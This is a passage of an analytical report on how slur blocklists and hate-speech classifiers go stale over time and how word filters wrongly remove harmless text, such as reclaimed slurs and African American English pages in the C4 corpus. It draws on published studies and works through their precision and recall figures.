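Much of the new use is casual. The Star's *Why the return of a long-rejected word is worrying US disability advocates* (2026) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, head of the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, used the word for social media influencers in a December 2025 post about a knitted hat. The Arc, an American disability organisation, argues that the word demeans disabled people even when the speaker aims it at someone else. On that view, a filter should also catch posts like Dhillon's.

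A list that still contains the R-word needs no new entry, though its moderators will have more matches to check. Other lists may now miss the word because somebody deleted it around 2019, when it seemed to be dying out. An entry for a slur that nobody uses takes almost no work to keep, so rarity alone is a poor reason to remove it. A maintainer should delete a word when most of its uses have become harmless, which isn't true of the R-word.

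### Hard cases

A word can become offensive in one country and lose much of its offensiveness in another. In June 2022, the American singer Lizzo released a new version of a song after disabled listeners objected to the word "spaz", and Beyoncé changed a lyric for the same reason that August. Many Americans knew the word only as slang for losing control, but in Britain it is a well-known insult for people with cerebral palsy. It comes from "spastic", a former medical term that became such a common taunt that the Spastics Society, a charity, renamed itself Scope in 1994. The British history is a clear case of the treadmill, while in America the word largely lost its connection with disability, much as "moron" did. A single international list will be wrong for one of the two countries, and a developer who filters web pages often doesn't know where the writer lives.

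Sometimes the people a word refers to disagree about whether it is offensive. In 2016, the *Washington Post* asked 504 Native Americans about the name of the Washington Redskins, an American football team, and nine in ten said it didn't bother them. *Unpacking the Mascot Debate* (Fryberg et al., 2020) surveyed about 1,000 Native Americans and found that roughly half were offended. The proportion was higher among people who often took part in tribal cultural practices. The two surveys used different questions and recruitment methods, so the gap between their results isn't evidence that opinion changed in four years. The team dropped the name in 2020.

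Many Roma consider "Gypsy" a slur, yet the census for England and Wales offers "Gypsy or Irish Traveller" as an ethnic category, and some of the people it describes prefer the word. Gao and colleagues left it off their list because most people on Twitter used it for a fashionable bohemian lifestyle. Their decision makes sense for a tool that needs reliable signs of hatred. But neither that decision nor a count of uses can settle whether the word is offensive, because the people who object may be a small part of those who write it.

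Political insults can also overlap with ethnicity. In May 2018, the Northern Irish MP Emma Little-Pengelly objected that "gammon" stereotypes people by skin colour and age. The insult is used only for white people, but not normally for a white man who shares the speaker's politics, so it doesn't derogate people simply for being white. By this report's definitions, it is a pejorative that is close to a slur. The Kenyan term "tugeges", which has political and ethnic overtones, is another borderline case. How a moderator classifies such a word may decide whether a platform's hate speech rules cover it, but the filter will make the same errors either way.

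Some words also become more offensive without going through any of the five processes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues mention terms for Asian people that grew more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic while their meaning stayed much the same. If such a word is already on a list, the maintainer only needs to change its severity rating, but if the maintainer had left it off as too mild, the list will now miss abuse.

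The table compares the five processes with the treadmill. The speeds come mostly from single examples, so they are only a rough guide.

| Process | Typical speed | Errors | Can adding or deleting an entry fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euphemism treadmill | Decades; about 30 years for the R-word | Misses at first; false alarms on older, neutral texts once listed | Mostly, by adding the word |
| New insulting sense | About a year for "gammon" | Misses if unlisted; false alarms if listed | Only where the insulting sense is the usual one |
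| Newly coined slur | Not measured | Misses | Yes, by adding the word |
| Code word | Days for "Operation Google" | Misses if unlisted; false alarms if listed | Rarely, and not for long |
| Reclamation | Decades for "queer"; some words never change for outsiders | False alarms | Only if most uses are now harmless; then delete the word |
| Return of a discredited word | Several years for the R-word, with jumps within a day or two | Misses if someone has deleted the word | Yes, by keeping or restoring the word |

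## What staleness means and how fast it sets in

A filter is stale if it has lost recall or precision because language or standards have changed since its last update. Single words change at different speeds. The R-word was polite for about 30 years, while the "Operation Google" code reached Twitter within days. One list can contain both sorts of word, so how fast the whole list goes stale depends on how much of the abuse each sort accounts for.

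Nobody seems to have directly measured how fast a slur list goes out of date. The published figures are for classifiers, and much of the decline in their scores has causes other than changes in slurs.

### Three kinds of staleness

A filter loses recall when abusers start using words that aren't on its list. It loses precision when harmless uses of a listed word become more common, as happened with "queer". It can also go stale when the standard for what counts as abuse changes, even if people write the same way as before.

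Changing what counts as abusive can move recall and precision in opposite directions. The filter in the earlier example flags 120 of 1,000 messages and catches 80 of the 100 abusive ones. If the platform tightens its rules so that 30 more messages count as abusive, and the filter already flagged 10 of them, precision rises from 67% to 75% (90 of 120) but recall falls from 80% to 69% (90 of 130). A moderator who read only the flagged messages would conclude that the filter had improved.

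The New Zealand surveys of offensive words indicate how far standards of offensiveness can shift. A maintainer who left the R-word off a list in 2013 because it seemed too mild would now be missing a word that far more people object to, even if its use had not increased.

A blocklist goes stale when it catches a smaller share of slurs than it used to, so gaps it had from the start don't count. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) compares an existing list of hate words with tweets that annotators had labelled as hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets with a listed word, there were 14.6 without one, so the list's recall was about 87%. The researchers hadn't used hate words to select the tweets. If they had searched with the list, every tweet would have contained a listed word, and recall would have been 100% however incomplete the list was.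 But they checked the list only once, so we can't tell whether it had ever caught more.

### Staleness as concept drift

In machine learning, concept drift means a change over time in the data that a model has to handle. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, apply the idea to abusive comments. They write X for the input, here the text of a message, and y for its label, abusive or not. Two quantities can change:

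- p(X) is the probability of each possible message, or how common different messages are. It changes when people discuss new topics or coin new words.
- p(y|X), read as "the probability of y given X", is the probability that a message with a given text is abusive. It changes when moderators start to judge the same text differently, for instance because of a new law.

Justen and colleagues think changes in p(X) are more likely than changes in p(y|X) in comment moderation. The list loses recall when abusers switch to unlisted words, which is a change in p(X), whereas a platform tightening its rules changes p(y|X).

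Lost precision is harder to classify as a change in p(X) or in p(y|X), because the answer depends on what X includes. Sentences calling a politician a gammon were rare before 2017 and are common now, but a recipe for gammon is as harmless as ever. If X is the whole sentence, only p(X) has changed. A blocklist, however, checks only whether the word is present. If X is the presence of "gammon", p(y|X) has risen, because a message containing the word is now more likely to be an insult. This probability is the precision of the blocklist entry. A model that uses the whole sentence may therefore cope with a new sense that makes a list entry wrong.

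A filter's precision can also change when the share of abusive messages changes, even if every word keeps its meaning. Suppose a filter always catches 80% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 messages are abusive, it flags 80 of them and 90 harmless ones, so its precision is 47%. If only 50 are abusive, it flags 40 of them and 95 harmless ones, and its precision falls to 30%. Justen and colleagues count this as concept drift, but neither language nor standards have changed, so it isn't staleness and new entries wouldn't help.

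### A simple model of decay

In this invented example, two lists each catch 90 of every 100 abusive messages when they are new. List A loses 2% of its remaining catch every month, so after t months it catches 90 × 0.98^t messages. List B has a stable core of old slurs that always catches 70 messages. Its other entries are code words and recent coinages, which catch 20 messages at first and lose 10% of their remaining catch every month, so after t months List B catches 70 + 20 × 0.9^t messages.

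| Months since last update | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 85 | 85 |
| 6 | 80 | 81 |
| 12 | 71 | 76 |
| 24 | 55 | 72 |

List A's catch halves about every 34 months, which is its half-life. List B has no single half-life, because the catch of its changeable entries halves in less than seven months, but the catch of the whole list never falls below 70.

The two lists lose almost the same amount of recall in the first three months. A maintainer who measured recall at the start and again after three months couldn't tell whether it would be 55 or 72 after two years.

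Lists of mainly long-established slurs probably behave more like list B. Real decay is also less smooth than in either formula, because campaigns and news events can change people's vocabulary within days. Recall can even rise without an update. When posts with the R-word tripled on X in January 2025, a list containing the word would probably have caught a larger share of the abuse there than it had a week earlier.

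### Has anyone tested a fixed list?

A direct test would run a list from a known date on labelled messages from later dates and measure how recall and precision changed. No published study appears to have done this for slurs. Many papers, including *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), describe fixed word lists as losing effectiveness over time, but they usually don't give a rate. Franzese and colleagues document 19 words that gained a derogatory sense, but they compare newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, and those periods are too broad to give a monthly or yearly rate.

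Mathew, Illendula and colleagues (2019) came closest to a direct test in *Hate begets Hate*, which used a list of 187 phrases to study Gab, a social network with very loose moderation. To check briefly whether the list worked equally well throughout, they picked 50 users with high hate scores from the first and last months of their data, October 2016 and June 2018, and labelled 1% of these users' posts. The list's recall differed by only one percentage point between the two months. Over the same 20 months, list A would have lost 30 points and list B 18.

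The test behind this result favoured the list in three ways. Mathew and colleagues had expanded the list with words and spellings that a language model found in Gab posts from the whole period, so it already included vocabulary from the last month. Their hate scores started from users who had posted listed words at least twice, which skews the scores towards people who keep using those words. Gab's users also had little reason to invent code words, because the site allowed hateful posts. Still, the result suggests that established slurs can remain a large part of abuse for almost two years where nobody removes them.

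Mathew and colleagues also checked precision. Two of them labelled a sample of posts containing listed words, and 95% of the posts on which they agreed were hateful. They didn't report this figure by month, so it doesn't show whether precision changed.

Some researchers track hatred over time by counting the posts that match a fixed list, which assumes that the list doesn't go stale. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) describes a sample of tweets from throughout 2022 that contained words from a hate speech lexicon. If hateful users had switched to words outside the lexicon during the year, the count would have fallen without any fall in hatred.

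### When abuse becomes rarer

Without direct tests, people usually cite studies of classifiers trained on old messages and tested on newer ones. These studies report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is very low: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A filter with 67% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.73. Some studies use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless messages.

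The best-known figures come from Contro l'odio ("Against Hate"), an Italian project that began monitoring tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in 2018. In 2020, its researchers published a test of two classifiers, a support vector machine (an older statistical method) and AlBERTo (a language model for Italian tweets). They trained both on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over the six months, AlBERTo's F1 for hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330, and the support vector machine's fell from 0.540 to 0.256.

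Later papers report this experiment's losses differently. Justen and colleagues give the losses for hateful tweets, 0.227 and 0.284. Franzese and colleagues report drops of more than 10–15% in macro F1. Macro F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.587 for AlBERTo and from 0.640 to 0.517 for the support vector machine, relative losses of 14% and 19%. The losses are smaller in macro F1 because it also includes the harmless tweets.

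None of these figures is good evidence of staleness, because hateful tweets became much rarer during the test. Annotators labelled 32.5% of the September tweets as hateful but only 8.6% of the February ones. A filter that flagged every tweet could never go stale, yet its F1 would have dropped from 0.49 to 0.16, a bigger loss than either classifier's.

Recall rose for both classifiers, with AlBERTo's going from 54% to 71%. AlBERTo also wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless tweets, up from about 17% to 24%. But if 32.5% of the February tweets had been hateful and AlBERTo's recall and false-flag rate for that month had stayed the same, its F1 would have been about 0.64, higher than in September. The researchers also suspected that the annotators had labelled the later tweets less consistently, so some of the apparent fall in hatred may be due to a change in labelling standards.

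The yearly scores in *Hatevolution* have the same weakness. Di Bonaventura and colleagues had 20 models classify Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a Singaporean dataset of online attacks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an F1 for hateful posts of 0.76 in 2017 and 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 for harmless posts stayed at about 0.74. They conclude that the models generalise poorly as language and attitudes shift.

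The paper doesn't give the share of hateful posts for each year, but we can work it out from the results for the model FLAN-T5-small. It correctly flagged no hateful posts in any year, and its scores for harmless posts are what we would expect if it labelled every post harmless. If it did, those scores depend only on the share of posts that were harmless, and they imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022.

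We calculate from those shares and GPT-4o's scores that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years. Its rate of wrongly flagging harmless posts rose modestly, from about 31% in 2017 to 36% in 2022. Most of the fall in its F1 came from the growing share of harmless posts in the data.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how a model handles language that appeared after its training. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, later than all the posts. The other models with a known cutoff have data running to at least September 2021, so any difficulty they have with a post from 2018 can't be due to the post being too new.

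Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared how the models ranked on the dated posts with how they ranked on four standard tests of hate speech detection. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but with only 20 models, the margins of error all included zero. A high rank on a standard test therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank on the dated posts, but the results are too uncertain to show that models that do well on the tests do worse on those posts.

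### Old and recent training data compared

The Contro l'odio researchers also tested an old and a recent classifier on the same messages, which avoids the problem of a changing share of abuse. On tweets from February 2019, AlBERTo had an F1 of 0.429 when they trained it on tweets from the previous five months, and 0.330 when they trained it on tweets from 2015 to 2017. Both training sets had 10,000 to 11,000 tweets, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the difference.

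But age may not explain all of it. The older tweets averaged 24 words, compared with 38 for the test tweets, because Twitter's tools had cut off the older ones at 140 characters. The researchers estimated that AlBERTo's training data should be no more than six months older than the tweets it classifies. This is a rough guide for one classifier and one subject, since the test covered only half a year.

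Justen and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a major German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850. The data includes these rejected comments, which researchers who collect only published comments never see. The classifiers used only the 3,000 most common words and word pairs, so they resemble a word list more closely than AlBERTo does.

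One classifier learned from comments posted before the test period, which began in November 2019. The other learned from the same number of comments spread over all 20 months, about a third of them from the test period. Neither training set included any of the comments used for testing. The table shows F1 for each month, apparently averaged over accepted and rejected comments.

| Test month | Older comments only | Older and recent comments | Difference |
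|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The difference averaged about 0.04 until February and 0.10 from March, when the coronavirus pandemic began to dominate the news. That looks more like a jump than the steady monthly loss in the decay model. The classifier trained on a mix that included recent comments also got worse, by 0.121, compared with 0.182 for the other classifier. The later comments may have been harder to classify, although two thirds of the mixed training set was also out of date by then.

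In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the comments into five four-month periods and took 5,007 comments from each. They trained a classifier on each period and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on comments from later periods, but by little or nothing on comments from earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest that news vocabulary accumulates, because later stories build on earlier ones. If abusive vocabulary accumulates similarly, a maintainer should add new words but not remove old ones just because of their age.

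A gap in time doesn't always lead to poor results. Sanguinetti's *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020* reports on an Italian competition in which the test messages came from a different period than the training messages. The best of 14 teams still achieved a macro F1 of 0.81. Without a test on messages from the training period, however, we can't tell how much the gap lowered the score.

### New topics or new slurs?

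A classifier can fail on newer messages because people are discussing new topics, even if their insults are the same. In the German comments, the most frequent new words of March and April 2020 were "corona", "coronavirus" and "covid", followed by a word for virologists. Across the whole test period, one of the few new words that a blocklist might contain was an insult meaning "Nazi pig". In the Italian tweets, the most distinctive words of January 2019 concerned the Sea-Watch, a rescue ship that the government had barred from its ports. The researchers had selected these tweets with neutral words such as "immigrant" and "Quran", so the sample wasn't designed to track changes in slurs.

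Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, investigated the role of topics in five sets of dated posts. They trained classifiers on 70% of each set and tested them on 15%. In the random version, they split the posts at random, so training and test posts came from the same period. In the chronological version, they trained on the earliest posts and tested on the latest. Both versions had the same share of abusive posts, so a change in that share can't explain the results.

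The table shows the results for the best classifier on each set.

| Posts | Period | Loss of F1 | Recall, random test | Recall, latest posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.129 | 84% | 40% |
| Italian tweets, hatred of immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 0.097 | 50% | 31% |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.008 | 55% | 42% |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 0.007 | 64% | 75% |
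| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.007 | 84% | 77% |

The largest drop in F1 was 0.169, for the language model RoBERTa on the tweets about sexism and racism. A simple classifier that only counted words dropped almost as much, by 0.160. Recall fell in four of the five sets, including the Spanish one. There, precision rose from 66% to 84%, so F1 barely moved despite a large increase in missed abuse.

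Time alone doesn't explain the losses, since the classifiers lost almost nothing on the Chinese comments, which covered eight years. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the search terms used to collect the posts. The Chinese team searched for general terms such as "feminism", while the search terms for the English tweets on sexism and racism included an Australian cooking show, *My Kitchen Rules*. Many of the latest abusive tweets attacked the show's contestants. Annotators who knew the show recognised the sexism, but the contestants' names rarely appeared in the training data, and the classifiers often labelled these tweets harmless.

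The classifiers' fall from 84% to 40% recall doesn't apply to a slur list. A list wouldn't have included the contestants' names, and it would have missed tweets that attacked them without using a slur, however recent the list was.

Jin and colleagues conclude that topic changes caused most of the losses. To test this, they removed words tied to particular topics from the English tweets and retrained the classifier. The loss in F1 shrank from 0.129 to 0.097, so about three quarters of it remained. This is weaker support than their conclusion suggests, but the test may understate the effect of topics, because a tweet about the cooking show is still about the cooking show without the names.

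They also counted swear words, using a list from Wiktionary. Among the English tweets on sexism and racism, 5.6% of the random test tweets and 8.4% of the latest tweets contained at least one swear word. The fixed list therefore matched more of the latest tweets, even though classifiers trained on older data missed more of the abuse in them. The count doesn't separate abusive from harmless tweets, and the Wiktionary list was probably newer than the tweets, so it isn't a test of staleness. But it does show that a drop in a classifier's score is a poor substitute for checking the list itself.

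We can't say whether a list generally goes out of date faster or slower than a classifier. A slur list contains few topic words, so changes in the news affect it less. But it can't use the rest of the sentence to recognise an unfamiliar insult, as a classifier sometimes can, so it may lose more accuracy when abusers change their words.

### Newer models and new words

Other tests focus on new words rather than all newer messages. In *Hatevolution*'s experiment with new words of all kinds, swapping in the new word changed GPT-4o's verdict in 9.4% of cases. The figure was 2.9% for Perspective, a Google service that scores text for abuse. The paper found no evidence that models did better with words from before their training cutoff.

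In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon of 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired an offensive or otherwise harmful use, and tested models on 490 harmful sentences containing such expressions. Perspective detected 5.9% of the sentences, GPT-4o detected 55.8%, and a November 2025 preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected 91.8%.

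Cui and colleagues think models with more recent knowledge recognise more of the new expressions, and the results on ordinary abuse support this. GPT-4o and Gemini were about equally accurate on sentences without new expressions, at 93% and 92%, so Gemini's large lead on the new ones probably isn't due to a better grasp of abuse in general. Cui and colleagues also describe a term that became popular in February 2024. An older model with training data up to October 2023 made up a meaning for the term and misjudged a sentence containing it.

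However, many of the harmful test sentences were probably easier than real posts, because another language model wrote them as examples of how people use each expression. The lexicon also includes only expressions whose harmful meaning appeared on the first page of search results, so a code word only a week old would be harder than the ones tested.

No published test appears to measure how well models released in 2026 recognise new slurs. These models have more recent training data, so they may well do better than the models tested so far, but new slurs will still appear after each model's training cutoff.

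### What a direct test would need

To measure how a list decays, a researcher would have to keep an unchanged copy and regularly collect a random sample of all new messages, including those the list doesn't match. Annotators would label the messages without knowing their dates or which ones the list had matched. The researcher would report recall and the share of harmless messages wrongly flagged, because neither depends directly on how common abuse is.

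Annotators could also relabel some of the original messages under the current rules to check whether the standard has changed. It has if the list's recall on those messages is lower with the new labels. The language has changed if recall is lower on new messages than on old ones labeled under the same rules.

The main obstacle is the amount of reading required. If one message in 100 is abusive, as in the earlier labelling example, a team has to read about 10,000 messages to measure recall on 100 abusive ones. With a new sample of that size each time, a fall from 90% to 85% after three months, as in the invented lists, could easily be chance, while list A's fall to 71% after a year would be too large for that.

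## What word lists wrongly remove

A blocklist entry can remove harmless text for three reasons. The word may always have had a common harmless meaning, as "sex" does in a biology textbook. It may have become harmless since someone listed it, as "queer" largely has. Or it may be harmless from some speakers and abusive from others, as many reclaimed slurs are.

An entry that was ambiguous from the start isn't stale, because it was just as imprecise when it was added. A reclaimed slur makes a list stale only if the reclamation began or spread after the list's last update. For instance, the Shutterstock list contains the variant of the N-word that ends in "a", which many Black Americans were already using among themselves well before Shutterstock published the list in 2012. The harmless text this entry removes therefore isn't a sign that the list is out of date.

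Audits of word lists usually count the harmless text that a list removes on a single date. Their figures show how imprecise the list is, but not how much of that imprecision comes from the list being out of date.

### How many matches are hateful?

For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online collection of words that internet users have identified as hate speech. They gathered 85.4 million tweets from the 33,458 users whose tweets matched, then drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three paid annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. A majority chose hate speech for only 5% of the tweets, a widely cited figure, and all of them did for 1.3%.

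Most of the other 95% were still offensive. A majority of raters called 76% of the tweets offensive and only 16.6% neither hateful nor offensive. The list's precision was therefore 5% for a filter meant to catch only hate speech, but about 81% for one meant to catch anything offensive.

Its precision for abuse probably lies in between. The offensive tweets included quoted rap lyrics and Black users' everyday use of a variant of the N-word, which few moderators would want to remove. They also included many sexist insults, which the annotators tended to treat as less serious than racist or homophobic ones.

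Some of the harmless tweets were in the sample only because Hatebase lists "bird" and "charlie", which people seldom use hatefully. These entries were ambiguous from the start. Davidson and colleagues recommend a smaller list with higher precision over a larger one with higher recall, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase.

Results depend on the site as well as the list. Mathew and colleagues got their much higher figure of 95% with a different list on Gab, a site that allowed hateful posts.

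### What C4 lost

The errors of the Shutterstock list in C4 are the best documented, because Dodge and colleagues could see exactly which pages it had removed. The list removed only 7.6% of pages, but these contained 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. A rule that deletes a page for a single match is therefore especially likely to remove long articles and books.

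Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and had a program sort them into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Although the list was made up largely of sexual words, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other clusters consisted of hate speech, so not all of the remaining 69% were removed wrongly, but others were about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and baby care.

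The researchers also checked whether pages that mention certain groups were more likely to disappear. They searched for 22 patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each pattern and removal:

PMI = log [ p(mention and removal) / (p(mention) × p(removal)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if pages that mention a group are removed at the average rate, and positive if they are removed more often. It was highest for words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual". The identity word didn't have to be on the list, because another word on the page could have triggered the removal.

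Some of these removals were what the filter's developers intended. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or not sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating.

The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues estimated which variety of English each page was in, using a model that another team had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data on the places the tweets came from. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

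In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same dialect model. The number of African American English pages fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. Three native speakers then checked a sample of the pages and found that the model was wrong more often than right. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the pages that the model rated 50–60% likely to contain it, and in only 23.0% of those it rated over 90% likely. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

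Part of the reported loss may therefore be spam unrelated to how Black Americans write. But Deas and colleagues also used a second program to look for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all 17 were less common after the word filter. The list probably removes the dialect disproportionately, though the 42% and 37% figures are too uncertain to show by how much.

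Filtering with the list also lowered the share of pages that the speakers judged inappropriate or stereotyped. Of the pages that remained, they still judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to imitate and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. These judgements are unreliable, because the three speakers agreed little about what was inappropriate and no more than would be expected by chance about what was a stereotype.

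### Are classifiers any fairer?

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared two word lists with three classifiers on the same web pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 crawl, found the names of people, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter would remove.

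| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list (shortened) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The Shutterstock list removed by far the most mentions of every group, but two of the classifiers had a larger gender imbalance. The list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men, compared with 3 times for FastText and about 4 times for profanity-check.

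Not all of the imbalance is error. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, and a developer who wants to exclude pornography will also exclude many of its performers. The study didn't measure how many of the removed sentences were harmless.

Some of the most frequent matches were obvious mistakes. For the shortened Hatebase list, the top five included "slave", "married to" and "of white". These phrases may have signalled hatred in the tweets behind the list, but on the wider web they also match history books and biographies. The Shutterstock list's top match was "dick", which is also a man's name, and the test used only sentences that named people.

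Results also varied between classifiers. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so which classifier is used matters as much as which list.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 model-based filters, some for abuse and others for language or general quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. They chose the test pages with the same unreliable dialect model, so the result may partly reflect how the filters treat lists of rappers' names. Still, replacing a word list with a model doesn't guarantee fairer results.

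In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove, considering both the harm of keeping each one and the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, including one that described a film character as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera.

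The 88.5% figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. It also covers two classifiers, not just the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, and the two students disagreed with each other about 15% of the time.

The same study reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about people who aren't transgender. The list therefore accounts for an unusually large share of the flags on transgender people, but these figures don't mean it would remove three quarters of everything written about them. The Hatebase list flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5% against 5.7%) because it contains few words specific to them.

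### Reclaimed slurs

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much it matters who uses a slur. They took tweets in which non-binary people had used slurs in apparently harmless ways but which an abuse classifier had rated highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight different slurs.

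Six transgender and non-binary annotators called 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful when they assumed that the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4% when they assumed that the author was an outsider. A blocklist with all eight slurs would remove every text, so its precision would be 15.5% under the first assumption and 82.4% under the second.

Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which defined pejorative use of a slur as harmful only when an outsider does it. But outsiders' posts were less likely to count as harmful if they quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to someone else's use of it.

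Dorn and colleagues also tested two abuse classifiers and three language models, including GPT-3.5. On 464 texts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, no model had an F1 above 0.24. That score makes the models look worse than they were, because only about 15 of the texts were harmful, judging by the published recall scores. A filter that flagged all 464 would have had an F1 of only 0.06. But the models still made many mistakes. We calculate from its precision and recall that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless texts when it had no information about the author beyond the text. All of these models are now several generations old.

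More recent work treats reclamation as a separate detection task. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 19 teams built systems to decide whether a tweet's author was reclaiming an LGBTQ-related term. One version of the task provided only the tweet, and the other added the author's profile description.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes one entry for the version of the task that included profiles. Writers were reclaiming a term in 207 of 1,086 Italian tweets (19%) and 133 of 876 Spanish ones (15%). The rest included both abusive uses and uses that were neither hostile nor reclaimed. The entry had a macro F1 of 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish. A system that never detected reclamation would have scored about 0.45.

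Tedeschini and Fasulo had expected better results from adding a second model, which estimated whether a tweet's author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ community. In their tests, a simpler system that read the tweet and profile together scored slightly higher in both languages, though the differences could have been chance. A platform that relied on the second model would be guessing at its users' sexual orientation to decide which words they may use, and the researchers acknowledge the privacy risks of profiling users this way.

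Platforms still make these errors. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) responds to a June 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews the company's moderation. The decision concerned five posts that Meta had removed from Facebook and Instagram for containing slurs:

- a clip from Greece in which a drag queen used a slur for gay men about themselves;
- a video in which a Turkish-speaking gay man in Berlin did the same;
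- a Spanish comment with a reclaimed word for Indigenous and mixed-race people in Ecuador;
- a rap battle in which a Black rapper used the N-word about himself and a white rapper answered with a slur for white people;
- a video from India about Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur.

Meta's rules allow slurs that people use about themselves or "in an empowering way", and the company restored all five posts after the Board raised them. It didn't explain whether a word list, a classifier or a human moderator had caused the removals. Five selected cases can't show how common such errors are, but they cover several languages and kinds of speech, and a keyword match alone would have removed all five posts. In the Indian case, even identifying the speaker wouldn't have prevented the error, because the word was part of someone's name.

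### The case for lists

Most of these studies conclude that developers should use word lists with great care, and Dodge and colleagues advise against using them to build web corpora at all. But lists take little computing power to run, and anyone can read them. Dodge and colleagues could work out what C4 had lost because its list was public. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent developers seldom release their filters or describe them in any detail, so outsiders can't do the same for most current models.

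A list's mistakes are also easy to trace and correct. If the entry "married to" is removing biographies, a maintainer can find it and delete it. Correcting a classifier that wrongly flags text in a dialect usually requires new labelled examples and more training, and the new version may make different mistakes.

The harmless pages that C4's filter removed differ from those it kept. C4 was still enormous after the filter, but more White-aligned English can't replace missing African American English, nor can pages on other subjects replace a discussion of same-sex marriage. A developer may still accept the loss to keep a model from learning slurs, since a single unprompted slur in a product for schools could do more damage than losing a few thousand articles. That argument would be stronger if the lost pages resembled those that remain.

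The argument also assumes that filtering makes a finished model less abusive, and that it doesn't make the model worse at recognising abuse.

### What filtering does to a model

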